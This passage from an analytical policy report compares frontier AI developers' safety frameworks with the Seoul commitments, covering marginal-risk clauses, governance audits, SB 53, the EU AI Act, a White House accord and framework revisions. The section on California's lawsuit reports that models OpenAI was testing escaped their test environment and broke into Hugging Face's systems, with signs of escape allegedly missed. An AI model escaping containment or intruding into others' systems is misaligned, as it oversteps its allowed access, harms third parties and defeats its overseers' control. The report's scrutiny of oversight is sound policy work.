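OpenAI has stricter conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements if it:

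- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could justify a lower standard than the other's, so the standard would stop falling. Anthropic's clause does not set a similar minimum.

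OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. Another provision in the framework has attracted less attention. When the Safety Advisory Group makes an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions do not apply to that provision, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without formally adjusting its requirements or telling the public.

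Google DeepMind considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model with dangerous misuse capabilities is safe enough to release, rather than treating a rival's conduct as an exception. If similarly capable models have few mitigations, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It may also accept security that merely matches what others apply to comparable models. The quotation in METR's comparison omits the words about marginal risk.

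Meta's threshold requires the comparison, because a model must "uniquely enable" a scenario to meet it. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asks whether a model would still meet the threshold if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. It also objects that a model must have all the capabilities a scenario requires, so one that helps with a single important step may not meet the threshold.

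When Microsoft assesses a model's risk under its Frontier Governance Framework, it similarly considers how much the model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rival's model could therefore lead Microsoft to judge its own model less risky and see less need for a halt.

### Whether the clauses contradict the pledge

One objection to the clauses is that Paragraph IV makes no exception for what rivals do. Another is that a promise to stop is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, because that is when a company will most want to continue. If each company may lower its safeguards when another does, the promise will not hold under competitive pressure. SaferAI warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

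Defenders of the clauses can reply that a company acting alone may give up a lot without making anyone safer, because attackers will use a rival's model instead. Google DeepMind similarly says that some safeguards are effective for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

A company may reach different decisions about a model if it considers the model's risk alone or only the risk it adds to that from models already released. Suppose a company will not release any model that would by itself create more than a 5% yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack. Its new model would create a 10% chance, so the company must withhold it. But if a rival's model has already raised the chance to 10%, and the new model would raise it to 11%, the company can say that its model adds only one percentage point, which is well below its limit. If three more companies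 reason the same way and each adds another point, the chance reaches 14%, although only the rival exceeded the limit.

The reply also assumes that one equally capable model can replace another. That may often be true, but the rival could fix its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw its model after an attack. These steps would do less good if a second company had meanwhile released a model that attackers could use. But withholding a model to prevent misuse may have little benefit if a nearly identical one is already freely available and can't be withdrawn.

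The text of the pledge, in AGORA's copy, supports the defenders more than the promise alone suggests. It refers to risks "posed by a model or system", which could mean the additional harm the model would cause. Companies may also define thresholds using deployment contexts and "other relevant risk factors", and they may change their approaches if they publish their reasons. A company could therefore set a marginal-risk threshold in advance and halt whenever a model crossed it.

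Meta comes closest to doing this because its threshold includes the comparison. Its framework is probably compatible with the letter of paragraph IV, but "uniquely" is so unclear that outsiders could struggle to tell when a model had crossed the threshold. The pledge says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has done so.

Anthropic's clause is much harder to reconcile with the pledge. For its biological and chemical weapons threshold, Anthropic compares a model with the online resources of 2023, so a rival's later model cannot bring Anthropic's own below the threshold. The company set its required safeguards to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels". If it later lowers them because a rival has none, it accepts a risk from its own model that it had called unacceptable. The footnote is also part of a policy that Anthropic says helps satisfy the Seoul commitments.

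OpenAI's clause has a milder form of the same problem. It compares biological capabilities with the tools of 2021 but would still relax the safeguards later. Its conditions could keep the additional harm small, but the companies promised to keep the risk from each model below a threshold, not just to avoid making the world's total risk meaningfully worse. Google DeepMind's approach is hard to judge because the company never sets an acceptable level of risk that a rival's conduct could excuse it from meeting.

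The argument about halting alone is therefore a serious argument for a different pledge, under which companies would stop only if their rivals did too. The companies could have negotiated this condition in Seoul, since they already knew that they were competing with one another and that other developers had not signed.

### A cyber model with failed safeguards

A hypothetical case shows how the provisions would work together. At the end of 2025, a company has a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and we assume it also reaches the top cyber level of every other company that has one. Testers repeatedly get around its safeguards against misuse. The company's security is good enough to prevent theft. A rival has already released an equally capable model with even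 weaker safeguards.

Under paragraph IV, if the company cannot find mitigations that work, it must not deploy the model or develop it further. The frameworks would lead to these results:

| Company | May it release the model? | May it continue development? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No, unless it rates the risk lower because of the rival's model | No, with the same exception |
| OpenAI | No, unless it relaxes its requirements | No, unless it specifies adequate safeguards or relaxes its requirements |
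| Amazon | No | Yes, because it promises no development halt |
| G42 | Only with restrictions | Yes, because its security is adequate |
| Meta | Unclear | Probably |
| Google DeepMind | Possibly | Yes, because its security is adequate |
| Anthropic | Yes, as far as its cyber provisions are concerned | Yes, on the same condition |

Microsoft's promise to halt is the closest to the pledge, because it covers both development and deployment and the sentence containing it makes no exception for what rivals do. But the promise applies only if Microsoft accepts that it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk, and it could avoid halting by concluding that its model adds little to what a rival's model already offers.

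OpenAI must stop development at first. Its framework describes security controls and example safeguards for High capability but leaves the Critical standard for later, so OpenAI has not yet met the condition for resuming. It could then try to use its marginal-risk clause, under which it needs to show only that its safeguards are more protective than the rival's. Because the rival's safeguards are weak, OpenAI's might meet that requirement even if they fail its own tests.

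OpenAI would find it harder to meet the condition that another release not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It might argue that attackers already had the rival's model, but a critic could answer that a second model gives them more opportunities and makes the first harder to contain. The framework has no number that would settle the dispute, so the chief executive would decide, subject to the board.

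Google DeepMind could reach the same result without a special clause. Its reviewers may consider whether another public model at the same capability level has less effective safeguards. If so, they may conclude that releasing their own model is "less likely to materially increase risk". They could still refuse the release, since this is one factor among several, but the framework doesn't require them to. Development could continue in either case because the failed safeguards matter only for external deployment.

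Meta could argue that its model does not "uniquely enable" the attacks, since the rival's model enables them too. The model would then not reach the Critical level, where development must stop. The next level down, High, means "Do not release". But Meta defines High as significant help that does not enable any of its catastrophic scenarios, and this model does enable one, so under a literal reading it fits neither level. Meta would presumably treat it as High, which would allow development to continue but not release. It could also decide that the model adds little to the help the rival's already provides, and place it lower.

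Anthropic has the weakest obligation in this case, although all four trackers ranked it first. Version 2.2 of its policy has no capability threshold for cyber operations, which Anthropic explains by saying that similar capabilities might also help defenders. It promises instead to consult experts, to test such models before or after deployment, and to consider limiting who can use them. A model this capable would probably also be tested for its ability to automate AI research, and reaching a threshold there would bring other safeguards into force. But the failed cyber safeguards alone would not require a halt, so Anthropic could continue without using its marginal-risk clause.

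The answers would change if the rival's safeguards worked well. OpenAI could not use its clause, which applies only when the rival lacks comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind could no longer argue that the additional risk was low. Meta's position would depend on whether its model counts as unique when the rival's is well protected. Microsoft would find it harder to argue that its model added little, because attackers could not easily misuse the rival's.

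The rival might be a company that never signed the Seoul commitments, or a signatory that never published a framework. The marginal-risk clauses do not distinguish such companies from those that have made their own promises to halt. If such a company released a dangerous model first, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft could therefore have grounds to continue.

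## Who can hold a company to its framework

Paragraphs VI to VIII of the Seoul commitments cover internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders, but they don't give anyone outside a company the power to enforce its framework. Until 2026, a company that ignored its own rules answered mainly to its directors and the public. California and the European Union have since turned parts of the pledge into legal duties. California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, although the cover page of his complaint cites older laws.

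### Who checks inside the company

At OpenAI, staff describe a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both before making recommendations, though the company's leaders can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from those leaders.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and deployment and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Under version 2.2 of the policy, staff can report violations to this officer anonymously. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

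In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI could not tell whether Anthropic's officer is supposed to make the risky decisions or challenge them. Risk managers in other industries usually separate the two jobs, because someone who has approved a launch has a reason to defend it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the reports and decisions, is the only clear oversight body outside a board of directors at any of the twelve companies.

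G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of four company officers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. G42 promises to send them detailed test results at least every six months. It also promises internal audits and an annual external audit of whether it complies with its framework.

SaferAI scored these arrangements separately. The table covers seven of the twelve companies.

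| Company | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee | Someone to challenge management | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
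| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

No company in the table scores above 50% in more than two columns. The median score for governance overall is 20%, while a company that combined the best provisions of all twelve would score 75%. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored 0% for internal audit. Internal auditors are employees, but they normally report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine.

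The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether a model may go ahead than at describing who checks the decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on how they decide.

Some of the zeros may reflect gaps in the documents rather than missing checks, since a company as large as Amazon has auditors for its finances and could use them for AI as well. But in paragraph VII the companies promised to be open about how they carry out paragraph VI, so a company that has good internal checks but doesn't mention them has kept its promise in paragraph VI and broken the one in paragraph VII.

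G42's high scores also warrant some caution, since SaferAI helped write G42's framework. SaferAI also suggests that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to act on their promises, which makes it easier for them to publish ambitious ones.

### What outsiders get to see

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year but limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote the required reports and got the right signatures without checking whether the reports were correct. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models with High capability and allows for outside stress-testing of its safeguards. It does not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework.

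None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, so SaferAI gave all of them 0% on that criterion. An evaluator who finds something alarming may therefore need the company's permission to publish it. The evaluator also depends on the company for access to its next model, which is a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75% for promising to tell the public about risks. Google DeepMind scored 25% because it lists the capabilities it tracks but does not commit to publishing system cards or other accounts of its risk assessments.

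Under Paragraph VII, companies should also share with trusted actors, such as their home governments, what they can't publish. Anthropic promises to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protections than its Level 2 standard, and G42 promises to give the government of the United Arab Emirates more detailed information than it publishes. Most of the others are vaguer. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less for sharing information with governments and other companies, and OpenAI got 10% because it does not specify what it would share.

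In practice, the American government now sees much more than this. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Commerce Department announced agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A month later, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a scheme under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the scheme "secretive". These arrangements let officials examine the models, but checking whether a developer followed its own framework would also require access to the company's internal reports and decisions.

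### From promise to legal duty

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties since 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Companies that signed the code's safety chapter and have models with systemic risk |
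| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Duty to halt | Only what the company's own framework promises | Under the code, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Enforcer | The state attorney general | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, and set up a working group to study the matter. The state later passed SB 53, a less strict law, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models.

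The statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. This makes the Seoul promise to publish a framework enforceable, along with much of paragraphs VI and VII. As in paragraph II, the framework must also cover the thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks, but the developer still chooses them.

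Other duties go beyond the pledge. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

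SB 53's main duties don't include halting. But a developer must comply with its own framework, so a framework's promise to halt could become enforceable. Suppose two companies covered by the law each have a model whose risks they can't control. One has written, as Microsoft did, that it "will pause development and deployment". The other, like Amazon, has promised only to withhold the model from customers. If both keep training, only the first has broken its framework.

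Companies have a reason to promise less, because writing that they "will" do something creates legal exposure that "may consider" does not. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and they can soften the wording then. According to SaferAI, it also remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. If a company promises in its framework to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, a prosecutor would first have to prove what the company meant by "acceptable".

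The fine is also small. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Delaying a major model by a week would probably cost the bigger company more. A public finding that it had broken its own safety policy might worry it more than the fine, especially if it were trying to sell shares.

SB 53 will not produce many of the missing frameworks either. A signatory that never published a framework must do so only if it exceeds the law's thresholds for both computing power and revenue. Samsung easily earns enough, but it would also have to train a very large model.

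The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model there, whether or not they signed the code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

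The code comes closest to the halting promise. Its signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment, as under the Seoul commitments, but a European regulator can now question it. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it. This could keep a model off the European market, though it would not necessarily stop the company from training it or selling it elsewhere.

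European fines are large enough to matter, since a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Finding out whether a company has done anything wrong is harder, because the AI Office starts with the information the company gives it.

On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety, security, monitoring and independent evaluation of models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The requests are legally binding, and companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation.

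By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. Several civil society groups were urging European leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. In their open letter, the groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

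Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. But the Commission has political reasons to be careful. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

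The older laws may be more useful to Bonta. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous. That could cost the company far more than $1 million per violation. He also doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its Preparedness Framework.

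Part of the case is about OpenAI's voluntary promises on safety and security, which Bonta calls deceptive. He alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for a misleading safety promise even in a place that has no law on frameworks. That could include statements a company makes to show that it is keeping the Seoul commitments, although the commitments themselves are not binding.

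OpenAI objects to being singled out. Its spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address it since the incident (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled.

Even the attorney general has had trouble getting information. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena before he sued, but his office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about such attacks (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A case under SB 53 could still follow, because he said he was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with Californian law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

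Private citizens can't sue a company for breaking SB 53, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the same incident are suing OpenAI under a law on computer access and fraud, and citing SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own.

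### The White House accord

The American government responded to the summer's incidents with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
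2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

This is more specific than paragraph VI and firmer than paragraph VIII, since a company that involves no outsiders can't comply with the accord just by saying so. It would be a substantial change for some of the six companies. In SaferAI's late 2025 assessment, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10% on external audit, and OpenAI was the only one of the six to score above 25% on having a board risk committee.

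But the accord leaves out the central promises made in Seoul. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* includes no thresholds and no promise to halt development or deployment. Companies must ensure that "any issues identified are remediated", but they could try to do that while training continues. An auditor would check whether the controls operate as intended, which would not help much if the intended controls were too weak.

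The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the quoted text doesn't require anyone to publish them. Companies choose their own auditors because the accord doesn't name a common one. It also sets no standard method of testing, though the companies promise to meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

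### Groundwork for law or a substitute for it

When the companies signed in Seoul, some supporters hoped the pledge would lead to regulation. The text of SB 53 offers some evidence that it did. The law requires developers to describe the thresholds they use, which is much easier to ask of an industry that already writes safety frameworks. The European code also requires frameworks with measurable levels of risk. Legislators could work from published examples, and companies that had voluntarily promised to write frameworks could not easily argue that the duty was impossible.

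Seoul's share of the credit is less clear. Three companies had frameworks before the summit, and California could have copied those. The EU did not need the pledge to decide on a law either, because its member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed. The pledge probably spread the frameworks to more companies, which made them look like normal practice.

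A law that copies normal practice is weaker than one that sets a common limit or requires particular tests. In California, the state can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the company still decides what the framework forbids. Legislators had been prepared to impose safety and testing duties in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It would go too far to blame the pledge for the veto, because Newsom's stated reason was the importance of getting the rules right, and he asked for further study.

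The case that promises have taken the place of law is strongest in Washington. More than two years after Seoul, six of the companies that made commitments there signed new promises with the US government, whose president opposes federal legislation. Duball calls the accord a stopgap. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks to Americans.

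The companies would answer that they are not trying to prevent legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it was "a start". But a company can support legislation in principle and still prefer a law that makes its existing practice the standard, and the steps the accord suggests codifying do not include thresholds or a halt.

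The obstacle to a federal law in 2026 was political. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". In the November elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times, which Uuk cites. That may make a federal law more likely, but Trump would have to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

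## How the frameworks were changed after publication

The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their frameworks because the science is still developing. The signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", but a company that changes its approach must tell the public and give its reasons. In AGORA's copy of the commitments, this rule comes before the eight numbered paragraphs and applies to all of them.

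The rule only requires companies to be open about changes to their frameworks and explain them. It does not stop a company from weakening its framework or specify how detailed the reasons must be. A company could therefore follow the rule while dropping something it promised elsewhere in the pledge, or break it by improving its framework without explaining the change.

All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 include a policy on updates. At that time, METR listed revisions by only four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta has since published a second version of its framework.

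### OpenAI's second version

In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework replaced the beta's rule that a model must score "medium" or lower after mitigations with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The beta gave outsiders a defined level to argue about, though the two rules might lead to the same decisions in practice. For example, METR notes that OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models as medium because they could help experts plan how to carry out known biological threats. Under version 2, outsiders can only question OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards are sufficient.

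Other changes narrowed or loosened OpenAI's framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and added its marginal-risk clause. It also dropped a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the beta version, OpenAI had admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI's competitors also had little or nothing in place for finding new kinds of risk.

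OpenAI announced version 2 in a public post, which meets at least the first half of the evolution rule. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules again, this time because of the Hugging Face incident.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

SaferAI was still grading the frameworks in 2025 when Google DeepMind and xAI replaced theirs, so it could compare the old and new wording directly. These are the main changes it found at Google DeepMind:

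| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Mentions "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
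| Safety cases | "Will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Monitoring after release | Four sources of evidence, including attempts at misuse | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors' models | No provision | A small added risk compared with competitors can help justify a release |

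A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework required the company to keep its safety case up to date as testers found new weaknesses, while version 3.0 lets the company decide whether an update is necessary.

The change to the AI research threshold could matter a lot. Version 2.0 gave an example of too much acceleration and specified which years to compare against. The replacement wording, "historical rates", could include years in which AI was already speeding up research. If progress in 2026 were running at 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate, a model that doubled the 2026 rate would have tripled the earlier one. A company whose threshold was a doubling would therefore reach it much later if it measured from 2026.

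Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for some of these changes, because testers can simulate a scenario more easily than they can decide whether a model understands "dual-use protocols". But SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes, and better science seems unlikely to explain why the company no longer names the councils that review its decisions.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. According to METR, the framework now treats misalignment as one of three main groups of dangerous capabilities, alongside misuse and AI research. Both additions are improvements, though still tentative. Google DeepMind now covers more risks than before but has promised less about several of them. It published version 3.1 in April 2026.

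### xAI's final version

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August. A company would normally hedge in a draft and commit itself in the final text, but xAI did the reverse. SaferAI found that the draft used "would" for xAI's commitments, where the August version uses "may" throughout.

In February, xAI committed to let outside red teams test its safeguards. In August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed its commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify". xAI added that outside red teams must be "vetted" as well as qualified, but this has little value if xAI doesn't have to invite any.

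The new wording also affects the parts of the framework that look precise, such as the 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted questions. On the first page, quoted by METR, xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so it is unclear whether xAI has promised to apply the limit.

SaferAI found no explanation from xAI, so the change fails the evolution rule even though xAI was free to change a draft and its lawyers might reasonably have objected to an unconditional promise to call the police.

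### Anthropic's earlier revisions

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times before the 2026 rewrite and published its reasons each time. These revisions show that a change can be hard to interpret even when the company explains it.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic extended the longest gap between full evaluations from three months to six. It admitted that its latest evaluations had been three days late under the old rule, but argued that the three-month schedule had made teams rush and a longer interval would produce better tests. Anthropic also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between its current models and a dangerous threshold. Its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and it said the science could not yet support confident predictions of this kind.

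Both explanations are plausible, and a three-day delay is trivial. But in both cases Anthropic fell short of a rule and then relaxed it, which a company would do whether it had learned the rule was impractical or found it inconvenient.

Anthropic made other parts of the same version stricter. It added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It also began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because a fixed set of tests might miss something. But a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, and would instead prompt only further tests and faster preparation.

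In version 2.1 of its framework, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one, saying that defining them so early would add "unnecessary complexity".

Version 2.2 followed in May 2025. Anthropic's Level 3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the company activated Level 3 safeguards for the first time that month. SaferAI warns that unexplained changes are especially worrying when they come close to an important deployment decision.

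Anthropic did explain this change, which allows outsiders to debate its reasoning. It argued that the biological threat depends on many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. A critic could answer that one employee could steal the weights and publish them, which would also give many people access.

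### What changed in Anthropic's version 3.0

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further, removing the unilateral promise to pause that had been in every earlier version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the new version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

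| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Anthropic keeps its own models' risk acceptable, whatever others do | Anthropic follows its own plan and recommends stricter standards for everyone |
| Pausing | "We will pause training" if security falls short | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Weapons | CBRN | Chemical and biological |
| Automated AI research | One threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher and another at dramatic acceleration | One threshold, at two years of progress in one |
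| Misalignment | A written case once a model reaches the lower AI research threshold | A separate threshold for "high-stakes sabotage" |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Outside review | Of procedures only | Also of the company's reasoning, for some Risk Reports |

Anthropic was close to its old threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic removed that threshold two weeks later. The remaining one requires a model to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

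The old threshold mainly obliged Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Version 3.0's sabotage threshold calls for a similar argument as soon as it is plausible that a widely used model could do serious, irreversible damage, which could happen earlier. Anthropic had also already promised a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it reached the threshold. It would therefore be unfair to say that Anthropic simply loosened its requirements, but the sabotage argument is now a recommendation for the industry that Anthropic only "expects" to follow.

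Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better on disclosure. Risk Reports must cover models that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale autonomous research, even if it never releases them. This addresses internal use, one of the gaps in the Seoul text. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and it promises to acknowledge when a model is dangerous, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

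Outside reviewers will see these reports with only legally necessary redactions and may publish their criticisms, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. None of the twelve companies promised evaluators that freedom when SaferAI graded them. Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. This applied to none of its models when version 3.0 came out. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers.

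Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out public goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic published a long account of what had and hadn't worked. It said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. It also gave three reasons why the policy could not continue unchanged.

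The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and a laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was inconclusive. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

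Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as the dangers of AI became clearer, but they instead put more emphasis on competitiveness and growth.

The third problem is that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models need. RAND, a research organisation, describes its highest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

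All three rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

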